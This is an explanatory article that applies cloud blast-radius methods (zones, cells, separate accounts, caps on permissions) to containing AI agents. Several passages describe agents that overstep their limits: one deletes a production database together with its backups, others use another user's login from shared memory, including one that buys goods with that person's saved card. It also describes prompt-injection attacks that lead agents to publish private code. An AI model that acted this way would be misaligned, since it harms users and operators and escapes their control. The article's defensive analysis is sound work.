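# Cloud blast-radius engineering as a template for containing AI agents

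## Blast radius in cloud computing and in AI agents

In computing, the blast radius of a fault, mistake or compromise is the most damage it can do before something stops it. The term is common among engineers at cloud providers, which rent out computing power from their own data centres. These engineers assume that parts of their systems will fail, so they separate those parts and set limits to keep one failure from reaching many customers. Writers on AI security now use the term for AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by calling tools that read or change other systems. The engineers' methods may not carry over to agents, because a cloud provider owns the systems it divides up, while an agent may do much of its work in systems that belong to somebody else.

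### Compartments in the cloud

Interruptions still happen in data centres with backup generators and spare network links. To limit their effect, Amazon Web Services (AWS) launched "availability zones" for its rented servers on 26 March 2008, according to *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS*, a 2018 retrospective from All Things Distributed. Each zone is one or more data centres, and no two zones may share a building, a power supply or a core network. AWS began with three zones in northern Virginia. A customer who runs servers in two zones should still have one set working when the other loses power.

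Soon afterwards Amazon opened a second region, or geographic group of zones, in Ireland. Its engineers considered joining the two regions in a seamless global network, in which the storage service S3 would have become "one big S3" whose data customers could change from either side of the Atlantic. They dropped the idea because errors could have spread from one region to the other, and instead gave each region its own full copy of every service.

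The zones also contain software mistakes, a use that Amazon came to value more than protection against power cuts. Staff often install a new version in one zone at a time, so that a bad release harms only that zone. But as the business grew, even the smallest zone served a great many customers, so Amazon also began to divide services within zones into cells. Each cell is a complete copy of a service and handles a fixed share of its customers.

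AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* traces cell-based design to the bulkheads of a ship, walls that divide its interior into watertight compartments so that a breach in the hull floods only one of them. Similarly, if ten cells share requests equally and one fails, 90% of the requests go through as before.

The comparison holds only if the builder controls the whole system. A shipbuilder owns the whole hull, and Amazon owns the power, the network and the software on both sides of every boundary it sets up, so it can decide what crosses.

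### What an agent can reach

The operator of an agent is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for it. An external system is one that the agent can act on but the operator neither owns nor configures, such as a bank or a partner's database. What an agent can do there depends on its tools, and several different tools can give it access to the same system. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the example of ChatGPT, which can reach a user's Google Drive files through a tool made for that purpose if the user enables it, through a browser with the user's login, or through a tool that runs code and holds the right access token.

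A small furniture workshop might run an AI agent for its office work. The agent reads and sends mail, keeps the calendar, pays with a company card and has a login for a timber supplier's ordering system. The workshop is the operator, and the mail and calendar provider, the card issuer and the supplier each run an external system. The workshop's own computer holds only the program that runs the agent and perhaps its passwords, so a barrier around that computer would leave almost everything of value outside.

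Suppose the workshop also has a web server for its shop. When the server fails, the pages usually stop loading and the workshop loses some sales until somebody restarts the machine, although a faulty release can keep writing wrong prices for hours. Now suppose the assistant misreads an order for 40 boards as 400. It places the order, pays for it, moves a month of deliveries in the calendar and emails customers the new dates. Nothing has crashed, and the other companies have no reason to refuse, because the login is valid, the card number is right and the mail comes from the workshop's own account. A stranger could cause the same outcome by hiding an instruction in a message that the assistant reads, an attack known as prompt injection.

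*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) defines an agent's blast radius as the resources and effects that one mistake or compromise can reach before someone must give new authorisation. The radius depends on the agent's credentials, its network routes and the other services that will act for it. A warning in the agent's instructions removes none of these. In a case the paper cites from spring 2026, a practitioner reported that an agent had deleted a production database in nine seconds, and that the backups were lost too because one credential gave access to both. The case rests on the practitioner's own account and doesn't show how often such failures happen, but any operator can check whether a single credential gives access to both production data and its backups.

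Estimating an agent's blast radius also means following indirect routes. The workshop's assistant has no login for the firm's accounting service, but it has access to the mailbox that receives the service's password resets, so it may be able to get in by resetting a password.

### Least privilege, or a cap on the consequences

The classic way to limit blast radius is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set down in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It holds that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of permissions that the job needs. Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error. They also wrote that fixed permissions are fairly easy to design, but that permissions become much more complex when running programs can request changes to them. To learn whether a person can read a file, one must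 also check whether that person can change the list of readers, and then who can change the rules for changing the list.

A general-purpose agent needs that sort of change. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers store code in "repositories". With one common kind of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can open. To summarise the open issues of one repository, it needs only two read-only tools. The next task may be to repair a failing build, which requires writing, and the one after that may involve another repository. If the operator grants every permission at the outset, an attacker could use the ones the task doesn't need. If the operator grants few, the assistant keeps requesting more, and people tend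 to approve such requests without much scrutiny. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of them. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the figure is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks, but it does suggest that requiring human approval seldom blocks an agent's actions.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues that a reviewer who checks permissions one by one can approve each of them and miss what they allow in combination. An assistant that can both read and send mail can forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, though either permission alone is fairly harmless.

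There is, however, a serious case that agents can be given narrower permissions than employees. Companies settled for broad roles because nobody could issue fresh permissions to each employee for each task. An agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, and *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that software can therefore work out the permissions when the task is assigned. An agent cannot misuse a credential it was never issued, however clever it becomes. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that the text can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt can ask for more than the user meant. Software could work out nearly all the permissions needed for "Order 40 boards of oak from our usual supplier," but very few of those needed for "Keep us in timber through the spring," and agents are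 worth having because they can take on open-ended requests like the second.

Even with only the permissions it needs, the assistant could ruin the workshop, because its job requires placing orders with the supplier. An operator can cap each order, but that doesn't limit the total across orders.

An alternative is therefore to bound the consequences by capping the total damage an agent can do, without listing in advance every action it needs. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) describes a detailed version of this approach. A trusted program beneath the agents keeps one running total of losses for the whole organisation. Before any action takes effect, the program adds the loss that would probably remain after refunds and other repairs, and it refuses the action if the total would exceed the limit.

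They tested the idea in a simulation of fifty purchasing agents. Each agent could spend up to $50,000 per order, with a limit on how often it could order, and the firm could tolerate $250,000 in unrecoverable losses. A price alert then made buying look sensible to all fifty at once. With only the individual limits in force, losses exceeded the firm's tolerance in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times that amount. With a thousand agents, they were 48 times the tolerance. The shared account kept losses within the tolerance in every run because it charged for more than the average loss. The firm recovered three quarters of an order's value on average, but the account charged 52% of the value, a loss that only one order in twenty would exceed. It therefore closed after roughly $480,000 of orders, and the actual loss was about $120,000, a little under half of what the firm could tolerate.

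This safety meant that the account let through only 14% of the burst, presumably refusing some good orders. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler make clear that the guarantee is also narrower than the results suggest. The account bounds the total charges, but these bound the loss only if somebody has set the right charge for each type of action and identified which losses tend to occur together. Setting the right charge is easier for financial losses than for a leaked customer list, where it is hard to say what the charge should be.

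Parkinson and colleagues put a budget on an agent's authority instead of on losses. The agent starts with a few permissions and can borrow others for limited periods, but each request uses more of the budget than the last, and some combinations of permissions are always forbidden. In their worked example, which was calculated and not tested experimentally, a hijacked agent tries to collect private code and publish it. The ban on certain combinations blocks publication, but the budget runs out only after the agent has had access to eight private repositories for between 11 and 18 minutes each, so the design limits the loss of control without preventing it.

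Official opinion still starts with least privilege. In May 2026 Singapore convened researchers, AI developers and government institutes to seek a consensus on AI safety. The resulting work, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists least privilege first among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The order partly follows the life of a system, from design to operation, but the contributors also treat least privilege as a baseline and found it to be among the clearest points of agreement in guidance from Singapore, the United States and China. They recommend adjusting permissions to the task and running the agent in an isolated environment. Their evidence consists of recommendations from developers and governments, and does not measure how much damage the principle prevents. Still, starting with least privilege seems right. Nobody has to estimate the damage from a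 permission that is never granted, and a cap can then limit the damage from those the task requires.

### How many tools can change things

How much this matters depends on what people let agents do. The broadest count so far, by Stein of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, covers public tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. Developers publish these tools in bundles called MCP servers. Stein collected 73,338 candidates from GitHub and a public registry, used a language model to discard any that were not working servers, and kept 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

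The same model then sorted the tools into those that read data, those that only analyse, and "action" tools that change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people checked 100 tools each and agreed with the model on 81% of them. Action tools make up 36% of the tools developers have published, but their share weighted by downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the sixteen months. Among servers that registered companies released, it rose from 21% to 71%.

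Much of the rise came from general-purpose tools, which give an agent access to a whole web browser or computer instead of one service. Their share of downloads rose from 41% to 50%, and 94% of general-purpose downloads included the ability to act. The number of servers that could carry out payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 by February 2026.

These figures count each download as one use of every tool in the bundle, but Stein could not observe whether an agent ever called those tools. Download data existed for only 3,854 of the servers, and private tools are not included. People agreed with the model about whether a server was general-purpose 72% of the time, which is only fair agreement after correcting for chance.

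The share of agent activity that takes place in other people's systems may be well below 65%, because Stein's "external environments" include files on the operator's own computer, and about 90% of the downloads were for software work. The browser figures are more relevant to blast radius. A company that publishes a narrow tool usually owns the service behind it and can refuse requests there, but Microsoft, which publishes the popular browser tool Playwright, does not own the websites that agents visit with it.

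### Who can refuse an action

An enforcement point is the component that can refuse an action, whatever the agent intends. Limits on an agent can differ in who runs the enforcement point and in whether that party also controls the place where the harm would happen. In Amazon's data centres, Amazon runs the enforcement point and controls that place. For the workshop's assistant, there are four possibilities.

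| Enforcement point | Example from the workshop | What the limit depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's own infrastructure | The office computer blocks connections to unknown addresses | The action has to pass through that computer |
| An operator's gateway in front of an external system | A small program holds the supplier login and orders at most 50 boards a week | The agent has no other route to the supplier |
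| The external party itself | The card issuer declines payments above a monthly limit | The other company offers such a limit and maintains it |
| Nobody | A customer books a fitter on the strength of a wrong delivery date | Nothing can refuse once the mail has arrived |

Cloud methods apply most directly to the operator's own infrastructure, which the operator can divide much as Amazon divides a zone. The operator can also stop the assistant entirely, but it cannot take back an order that the supplier has already accepted.

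For platforms whose permissions are too coarse to separate a harmless request from a destructive one, Jarmak suggests a gateway, a service the operator places in front of the platform that accepts only requests of a fixed form. If the operator has neither a gateway nor an environment whose contents are expendable, a person has to approve each dangerous step. A gateway restricts only the requests that pass through it. The workshop's gateway may limit the ordering system to 50 boards a week, but the assistant can still write to the supplier's sales desk and ask for 400.

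A limit enforced by the external party does not have this weakness, because every route to the harm goes through that party. The card issuer's ceiling holds whether the assistant pays through a gateway or types the card number into a web page. But the operator can use only the limits that the other company offers. GitHub, for example, issues tokens on request that can only read a single repository. Parkinson and colleagues describe an attack in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to publish its user's private code. A token restricted to reading that public repository would have prevented it. A timber supplier with one login per customer and no maximum order offers no comparable limit.

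The remaining harms are those that nobody is in a position to block. The mail provider can cap how many messages the workshop's account sends in a day, but it cannot tell a wrong delivery date from a right one, and one message with the wrong date is enough to cause harm.

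## Cells: independent copies of a system

A company can build cells without owning data centres. AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2023) is a manual for customers who want to divide their services the way Amazon divides its own. It covers the parts of the design and the conditions under which it works.

### The parts of the design

Suppose the timber supplier's ordering system serves 1,000 workshops from one set of web servers and one database. A fault in the database would stop all 1,000 from ordering. To build cells, the supplier's engineers first choose a partition key, the value that determines which part of the system handles a request. AWS advises choosing a key that follows the "grain" of the service, meaning the way its work already divides. Workshops don't need each other's orders, and nearly every request carries a customer number, so the customer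 number makes a good key.

The engineers then build ten complete copies of the system, called cells. Each cell has its own web servers and database and serves 100 workshops. The cells share no data and don't call one another, and AWS encourages its customers to put them in separate accounts. The supplier may not need more hardware, since thirty servers can be split into ten groups of three.

A cell router in front of the cells reads the customer number on each request and passes the request to that customer's cell. A simple rule is to divide the number by ten and use the remainder, which sends customer 412 to cell 2. But if the supplier adds an eleventh cell and divides by eleven instead, the remainder changes for about 91% of customers, and their records have to move. AWS therefore describes a two-step rule. The router sorts customers into a large fixed number of buckets, perhaps tens of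 thousands, then looks up each bucket's cell in a table. A new cell takes over some buckets and the rest stay where they are. Engineers also keep a list of exceptions so they can send a particular customer to a particular cell for testing or quarantine.

The control plane creates cells, assigns new customers to them and moves existing ones. To move a workshop, it copies the records to the new cell, makes the copy the official version, redirects the workshop's requests and deletes the old records. According to AWS, control planes fail more often than the parts of a service that handle everyday requests, so the router can keep its own copy of the customer map in memory. Existing workshops can then still order if the control plane breaks, though the supplier can't sign up new ones until it works again.

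Every cell has a fixed maximum size. Engineers load a test cell until it breaks and set the limit some way below that point. When the business grows, they add cells and leave the old ones as they are. This makes testing at full size affordable, because engineers only have to simulate the traffic of 100 workshops rather than that of all customers at once, which few companies could do. The limit must leave room for the largest customer. A furniture chain too big for one cell would need a second part to its key, such as the branch, or several cells to itself.

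Engineers release new software to one cell, or a few cells, at a time. The first may carry only artificial or unimportant traffic. If errors rise, the engineers return to the previous version before the new one has reached every customer. Even well-tested software brings new flaws, according to Brooker (2022), an engineer at AWS, because the real world is more complex and weirder than any testing programme. Cells also limit the damage from "poison pill" requests, which crash whatever program handles them. A customer that keeps sending one can bring down only its own cell. Amazon uses cells in Hyperplane, an internal service behind several of its networking products, according to All Things Distributed.

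### The arithmetic of cells

With *n* cells of equal size, the failure of one affects 1/*n* of the customers. For the supplier, with ten cells, that is 100 of 1,000 workshops. Adding cells reduces the worst case but not the expected share of customers who lose service. If each cell has a probability *p* of failing in a given month, that share is *n* × *p* × 1/*n*, which equals *p* for any number of cells. With *p* at 1%, the figures are as follows.

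| Number of cells | Customers hit when one cell fails | Chance that at least one cell fails | Chance that every cell fails | Expected share of customers hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1% | 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9.6% | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1% |

The probabilities of at least one failure and of total failure hold only if the cells fail independently. The expected share does not depend on independence, so a fault common to all the cells leaves it unchanged but can make them all fail at once.

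The supplier therefore trades a rare total outage for frequent small ones, and with 100 cells its engineers would have to repair a failure in most months. AWS asks whether it is better for all customers to see 5% of their requests fail, or for 5% of customers to see every request fail. In the first case a workshop can retry a failed order, while in the second a workshop in a failed cell can't order at all, though 950 others are unaffected. Cells suit a business for which one total stoppage would be much worse than twenty partial ones, and AWS has in mind companies such as financial firms on which an economy depends.

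AWS also claims that cells reduce average downtime. A cell that is kept within a tested size limit should fail less often than a large system that keeps growing beyond the size at which it was tested. It should also take less time to repair, because there are fewer machines to examine. Suppose that an undivided ordering system fails once a year for four hours. If it were split into ten cells that each failed as often and for as long, there would be ten incidents a year, and the average workshop would still lose four hours. If each cell failed only once every two years and took two hours to repair, the average workshop would lose one hour a year, a quarter as much.

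Those numbers are invented, because AWS gives reasons for its claim but no failure rates. The argument from size is persuasive, since engineers have already run a cell at the largest load it will ever carry. AWS also argues that cells improve reliability because engineers can withdraw a bad release after it has reached only a few of them. This argument is weaker, because it is an example of containment and not a separate gain in reliability. AWS acknowledges that cells need extra infrastructure, special tools for running many copies and a router, and it does not recommend them for every service.

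### Looking for a partition key in an agent's work

The design contains failures only if the cells share no data and rarely call each other, and the router has almost no logic. Even then, it doesn't protect against the failure of something all the cells depend on.

The workshop's assistant runs into trouble earlier, when choosing a partition key. A single order for 40 boards of oak might include wood for three customers' tables, be charged to one card, and have a delivery date that shifts several calendar entries. If the workshop divided the assistant's work by customer, the order would belong to three cells. If it divided the work by supplier, emails about late tables would go to customers in every cell. If it divided the work by system, with one agent for mail and another for ordering, nearly every task would cross a boundary. AWS accepts that some requests will cross cells whatever the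 key, but it wants them to be a minority. For an assistant, they are most of the job, because people hand over tasks like this to avoid going from system to system themselves.

Requests to an agent also often lack the key. The supplier's website sends a customer number with each click, while an email may say only "Same as last time, but to my mother's address," leaving the assistant to work out whose record to open. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes a simulated shop in which two customers matched the same search. When the search returned the wrong customer first, agents changed that customer's account and leaked data from it. Showing the agents every match reduced both harms, but even a partly masked list revealed the other customer's street.

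A better remedy was to change the search so that the server checked the street the user gave. If the user was truthful, the agent could not receive the wrong record. Agents completed about as many tasks as they did when only one customer matched. An impostor who knew the street could still get through, so a real shop would also have to authenticate its users. The partition held because the system that kept the records enforced it. If the workshop's customer list is in an external system that returns only the most likely match, the workshop can't add this check there and has to put a gateway in front of that system or do without the check.

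### The agent as a shared component

The workshop could start five copies of its assistant and give each a fifth of the customers, but all five would write to the same calendar and spend from the same card. If one copy entered a wrong date, the others would base their plans on it, much as agents in the smart-home experiment in *Airlock* (2026) adopted a corrupted calendar booking in every faulted run.

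Suppose the workshop also gives the assistant logins for its accounting service and a parcel carrier. The assistant can now act at five companies, including the mail provider, the card issuer and the timber supplier. These companies have separate buildings, staff and software, so in some ways they are better isolated than Amazon's cells. A fault at the timber supplier has almost no way of reaching the card issuer except through the assistant. When the assistant misread 40 as 400, its mistake passed through three of the companies, even though each processed its part correctly.

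In a cell-based system, only the router connects to every cell, and AWS describes it as a single point of failure. The remedy is to keep the router simple enough that engineers can always understand its behaviour and test it thoroughly. It reads a number, looks up a cell and forwards the request. The assistant is just as central, but it reads free text, some of it from strangers, and chooses both which system to call and what to write there. A successful prompt injection can change those choices, as if a customer's order could rewrite the routing table. Nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of the messages the assistant might receive.

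AWS's *Design principles* for agents recommends breaking large agents into single-purpose ones with explicit limits. The workshop could give one agent the mailbox and another the supplier login, and allow the first to send the second only a product code and a quantity. A stranger's email could then make the ordering agent place an order, but nothing else. This is worth doing, but it applies least privilege and does not create two cells. The first agent can still send a quantity of 400 instead of 40, and if either agent stops working, the order doesn't go out.

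Dividing a system into cells also leaves shared dependencies in place. AWS estimates that if a service keeps each cell in one of three zones, the failure of one zone cuts off a third of its customers, however small the cells are. Copies of an AI assistant usually depend on the same model. An update that makes the model misread quantities can affect every copy on the same day, in which case a hundred copies offer little more protection than one.

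### One agent instance per customer

Cells do carry over to AI agents when the operator's customers are unrelated. Suppose a software firm runs assistants for 1,000 workshops. The workshop is a natural partition key because each request arrives with a login that identifies the workshop. The firm can give each workshop its own instance of the agent, with separate memory and credentials. An instruction hidden in one workshop's mail then endangers only that workshop.

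This limits the damage to a thousandth of the firm's customers, but it does not protect the workshop, because everything the workshop has entrusted to the assistant is in the cell that failed.

AWS sells infrastructure for this kind of separation. Its AgentCore Runtime gives each user session a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own memory and files, and destroys the machine when the session ends. But according to AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, the service does not check which session belongs to which user, so the firm's own software has to keep track. Any code inside the machine can also obtain the credentials that the firm has assigned to it. If the firm assigns the same credentials to every workshop, with access to all 1,000 workshops' files, a hijacked agent can read them all without leaving its own machine.

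Instances may also share memory, since many agents save notes from one session for use in another. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of pooling these notes by filling a shared store with 763 logins belonging to 99 simulated users and retrieving five notes for each task. The retrieved notes included another user's login for 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required. Other ways of writing and searching the notes gave figures between 28.9% and 99.6%, and only a separate store for each user kept other users' logins out of the results.

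With notes in their ordinary form, the agents used these logins in at most 3 of 60 runs. In a deliberately dangerous case that So and colleagues set up next, the user's own login was missing and the notes presented another person's login as the user's. Seven models used it in 80–94% of runs and changed the other person's account in up to 43%. In one run with a different wording, the agent bought earbuds with the other person's saved card and passed all nine of the benchmark's checks.

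Naming the owner in each note cut misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 matched runs, but much of it returned when the owner was recorded wrongly. The result doesn't show how often such mistakes happen in practice. Naming the owner works only if the model uses the name, while a separate store works with any model because the other person's login never reaches the agent. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises experiments by Mudgal and colleagues in which separate stores also blocked leaks between users, as did software that checked who owned each note.

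AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* describes how an operator can enforce the separation outside the agent. The session determines which part of the store the agent uses, and a permission rule blocks access to the parts that belong to others, even if the agent requests them by mistake. AWS allows sharing that somebody has designed and authorised, such as a product manual that every support agent reads.

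The drawback of complete separation is that one workshop's assistant can't learn from another's. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, compared agents that had only their own user's memory with agents that could also draw on a shared pool of procedures. On a test of web browsing, sharing raised the proportion of correct steps by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points, depending on the model. The test conditions favoured sharing, because the user's own history contained nothing about the website being used. When agents could also see other users' preferences, their average success on a test of personal assistance fell.

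The firm could therefore share instructions for using the supplier's website and keep each workshop's preferences and logins separate. But a bad shared instruction could reach all 1,000 workshops, so a gain of a few points seems a poor reason to let agents add instructions without review.

### Releasing a new agent version in stages

The firm can also change its agents a few workshops at a time. In *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities*, AWS applies staged release to prompts, tool permissions and the limits on an agent's decisions. It warns against treating a new prompt as low-risk because it involves no new code. A new version should start with 5–10% of traffic and spread only if the measurements stay good. If they worsen, an automatic procedure should take no more than five minutes to restore the last version the team marked as reliable. That may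 not be the previous version, which could be an hour old and unproven. AWS advises teams to rehearse the procedure every quarter.

The firm would do better to roll out the new version by workshop than by share of traffic. If it sends a random 5% of requests to the new version, a workshop that makes 20 requests a day has a 64% chance of reaching it on the first day, and nearly every workshop will reach it within a week. If the firm instead assigns 50 workshops to the new version and keeps them there, the other 950 are not exposed to it.

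The trial also has to last long enough for errors to occur and be noticed. Suppose the new version mishandles one request in 1,000, and the 50 workshops make 1,000 requests a day between them. The chance that no error occurs is 37% on the first day and less than one in 1,000 over a week, but somebody still has to notice the error. A crashed cell sets off an alarm, whereas a mistaken order for 400 boards looks like any other order until the timber arrives, and restoring the old version doesn't undo the purchase.

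Separate instances and staged releases both work because the firm runs the machines, the memory store and the router that assigns workshops to versions. It may rent all of these from AWS, but it configures them and can make them reject requests. If another company supplies the model, the firm has less control over it, because it can keep 950 workshops on the old model only while the supplier still offers that model.

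Cells stay separate in an external system only if the company that runs it also keeps them separate. If every workshop has its own login at the timber supplier, a hijacked instance can order only in that workshop's name. But if the firm has negotiated a bulk discount and gives all the instances one login, any of them can place orders at the expense of all 1,000 workshops, and the supplier can't block one instance without blocking them all.

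## Separate accounts and tenants

Putting cells in separate accounts, as AWS encourages, separates permissions as well as machines. An account is a cloud provider's container for resources, credentials, quotas and billing, and other accounts can't access it unless somebody grants them permission. AWS calls the account the foundational security boundary of its cloud. The equivalent is the project in Google Cloud and the subscription in Microsoft Azure. Every Google Cloud resource must belong to a project, according to Google Cloud's *Organize resources*.

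### What an account separates

Suppose the software firm that runs assistants for 1,000 workshops keeps its live service in one AWS account and its programmers' experiments in another. A programmer with every permission in the experimental account can delete every server there but can't open a file in the live account, because outsiders have no access by default, as AWS notes. The experiments also have their own bill. Quotas apply to each account separately, so a runaway test that exhausts its request quota doesn't reduce the live service's quota.

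Accounts limit the damage from credentials misused by a thief or by an employee who makes a mistake, while zones and cells limit the damage from broken equipment and bad software. An account does not protect against a power cut, because it isn't tied to a physical location. Microsoft describes subscriptions as logical constructs with no tie to a region, so one subscription can include servers in several countries, and two subscriptions can depend on the same building.

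Programs in different accounts sometimes have to work together. The firm's invoicing program, in a third account, might need to read usage records in the live account. Under AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic*, a policy in the invoicing account must allow the program to make the request, and a policy on the records must allow the program to read them. An intruder who takes over the invoicing account can write the first policy but not the second. However, the intruder can use every permission that other accounts have already granted to the program. The blast radius of an account is therefore its contents plus whatever other accounts have given it access to.

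A coarse boundary such as an account is easier to check than a long list of detailed permissions. AWS gives the example of storage that anyone on the internet can read. A company can reserve a few accounts for public storage and ban it in all the others. Nobody then has to check each folder to see whether it was made public on purpose.

The main drawback of separate accounts is the administrative work. Microsoft advises companies to create subscriptions automatically and to keep separate ones for monitoring, network connections and identity. Those three serve all the rest, so an intruder in the identity subscription could probably get into many others. Like a cell router, the identity subscription needs stricter protection than anything behind it.

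### Caps on an account's administrator

An administrator can normally grant any permission inside an account. To set limits that administrators can't lift, a company groups its accounts into an organisation and attaches policies from above. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* explains how this works. A service control policy sets the most that anyone in an account can be allowed to do, but grants nothing itself. Let *G* be the set of actions that policies inside the account allow a user, and let *C*₁ to *C*ₙ be the sets that each level of the organisation above it permits. The user can perform only the actions that appear in every set:

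*G* ∩ *C*₁ ∩ *C*₂ ∩ … ∩ *C*ₙ

If the firm's top-level policy forbids deleting activity logs, a user can't delete them even if an administrator further down grants that user full permissions. The limit applies even to the account's root user, the login that otherwise has complete control.

This eases the problem Saltzer and Schroeder raised about programs that can request changes to their own permissions. An agent with administrator rights can rewrite *G* freely, but nobody has to predict what it will do, because the resulting permissions stay within the caps.

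However, service control policies don't affect the management account, from which the company runs the organisation, so an agent should never have credentials there. They don't affect "service-linked roles", through which AWS's own services work with one another. They also don't affect outsiders, so if the policy on a storage folder lets another company read it, the owner's service control policy won't stop that company. AWS's *Org Management account* describes a companion policy, the resource control policy, which can restrict who uses a resource.

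AWS warns that an intruder may also be able to take an account out of its organisation, which disables all these controls at once. A new AWS service, available to a limited number of customers, blocks this with a policy that customers can't change. The policy bars everyone in a project from closing the project's account or taking it out of the organisation.

A faulty cap applied at the top can lock people throughout the company out of services they need, so AWS strongly recommends trying each one on a few accounts first. Switching off the whole policy type behind these caps removes all of them, and switching it on again doesn't restore them.

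The other providers' rules differ in ways that affect how firmly an organisation can limit permissions. In Google Cloud, lower levels of an organisation can replace some inherited policies and add to the permissions granted above them. Google's deny policies override any such permission, so they come closest to AWS's caps. In Azure, each subscription relies on one directory of users, and anyone with the right permissions can move it to a different directory. Microsoft recommends a setting that blocks such moves by everyone except a short list of staff.

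### Tenants in a shared service

Most of the services a small business uses put many customers, called tenants, on one system. (Microsoft also uses "tenant" for a company's directory of users, which it notes is a different concept.) Microsoft's *Tenancy models for a multitenant solution* compares several ways the owner of a service can separate its tenants. Part of the table's last column comes from Microsoft, and the rest follows from the designs.

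| Model | What separates the tenants | Cost | Failure it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | Each tenant has its own servers and database | Rises in step with the number of tenants | A mistake in the program that sets up and updates every copy |
| Shared | The software checks the tenant on each request | Lowest per tenant | A missing check exposes other tenants' data, and one fault can stop the service for all |
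| Mixed | Tenants share some parts and have others to themselves | In between, with more complicated software | A flaw in the shared part |

Microsoft estimates that dedicated infrastructure for 100 tenants will probably cost 100 times as much as for one. Dedicated infrastructure suits a service with few customers or strict legal duties, such as software for law firms.

In a fully shared system, one database might hold the orders of all 1,000 workshops, each order marked with a customer number. Every query has to include the right number, and a programmer who forgets it may show one workshop everybody's orders. AWS's *The isolation mindset* says it is unrealistic to expect programmers never to make this mistake, and recommends a common mechanism, hidden from them, that applies the rule. It also warns against relying on the login page, which can establish that a request comes from workshop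 412 but doesn't stop faulty code from returning workshop 413's orders.

The cloud's own permissions help less when tenants share a server. Engineers can limit a server that works for one tenant to that tenant's files, but a shared server needs permissions wide enough for all its tenants, as AWS's *Implementing pool isolation* explains. AWS now keeps that guide only for historical reference, but the problem remains. It is harder with agents because they compose their own requests. On an ordinary shared server, programmers write the queries in advance and can add a check to each one.

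AWS's *The bridge model* says that many services end up with a mixture. The firm could run one website for all the workshops and give each its own database, so that a busy workshop doesn't slow down the others' databases. But if the web server has the passwords to all 1,000 databases, a flaw in that server exposes every one of them. Microsoft advises testing any of these models for leaks between tenants, which is sensible because researchers have found such leaks even in the large clouds. A workshop that uses the service can't run most of these tests, and usually can't tell which model its supplier has chosen.

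### An account for an agent

An operator can also limit the damage an agent can do by running it in a separate account. Suppose the software firm wants an agent to test a new version of its database. The firm opens an account, fills it with invented orders and gives the agent every permission there. If the agent deleted everything in the account, the firm would lose only invented orders.

An agent in its own account can still use any permissions that other accounts have granted it, and it can run up a bill until a quota or a person stops it. It can also contact strangers over the internet unless the firm restricts outbound traffic. AWS suggests cost budgets for experimental accounts, which it divides into sandbox and development accounts. Sandbox accounts offer the most freedom and typically have no connection to the company's internal systems, while development accounts have limited access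 to company data. An agent often needs real data to be useful, but every grant that supplies it increases the blast radius.

Separate accounts could also help in the case Jarmak cites, where an agent deleted a database and the backups were lost with it. Jarmak advises keeping the means of recovery outside the part of the system that may fail. The firm could keep its backups in a second account, whose policies let the production account add files but not delete or overwrite them. An agent with full control of production could still destroy the live database, but the firm would lose only the changes made since the last backup. A routine recovery test may not reveal the need for this separation because, as Jarmak notes, a recovery procedure can pass its test while relying on credentials that would also let a thief destroy the backups.

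Cloud providers also sell smaller compartments, such as the virtual machine that AWS's AgentCore gives each user session. According to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, the machine shuts down by default after 15 minutes of inactivity or eight hours in total, and the next request starts a new one. InfoQ (2026) reports that Microsoft's hosted agents have similar machines, but that the service restores home directories and files when a session resumes. AWS offers persistent storage as an option. Persistent storage helps with long tasks, but if an attacker has planted an instruction in a saved file, it will still be there when the new machine starts.

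What the agent can do outside its machine depends on the identity it uses.

### Identities for agents

Cloud programs have often used service accounts, logins that several programs can share. In 2026, Google and Microsoft offered identities for individual agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* covered Google's announcement in April, and Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026) treats Microsoft's version as generally available by 1 May. When an agent has its own identity, an administrator can give it its own permissions, trace what it did and shut it off without affecting anyone else. In setting out the consensus from the Singapore meeting, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list traceable identity directly after least privilege among their principles for agents.

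Google Cloud ties each agent's identity to the resource that runs the agent and issues the identity a certificate that lasts 24 hours. An access token for Google's services works only with that certificate, so a thief who copies the token alone can't use it from another machine. A company can also set a "principal access boundary", which limits the resources an agent can access whatever permissions it receives. If the company deletes an agent, the agent's permissions become inactive but stay on file until somebody removes them. A replacement with the same name and code gets a new identity and doesn't inherit the old permissions.

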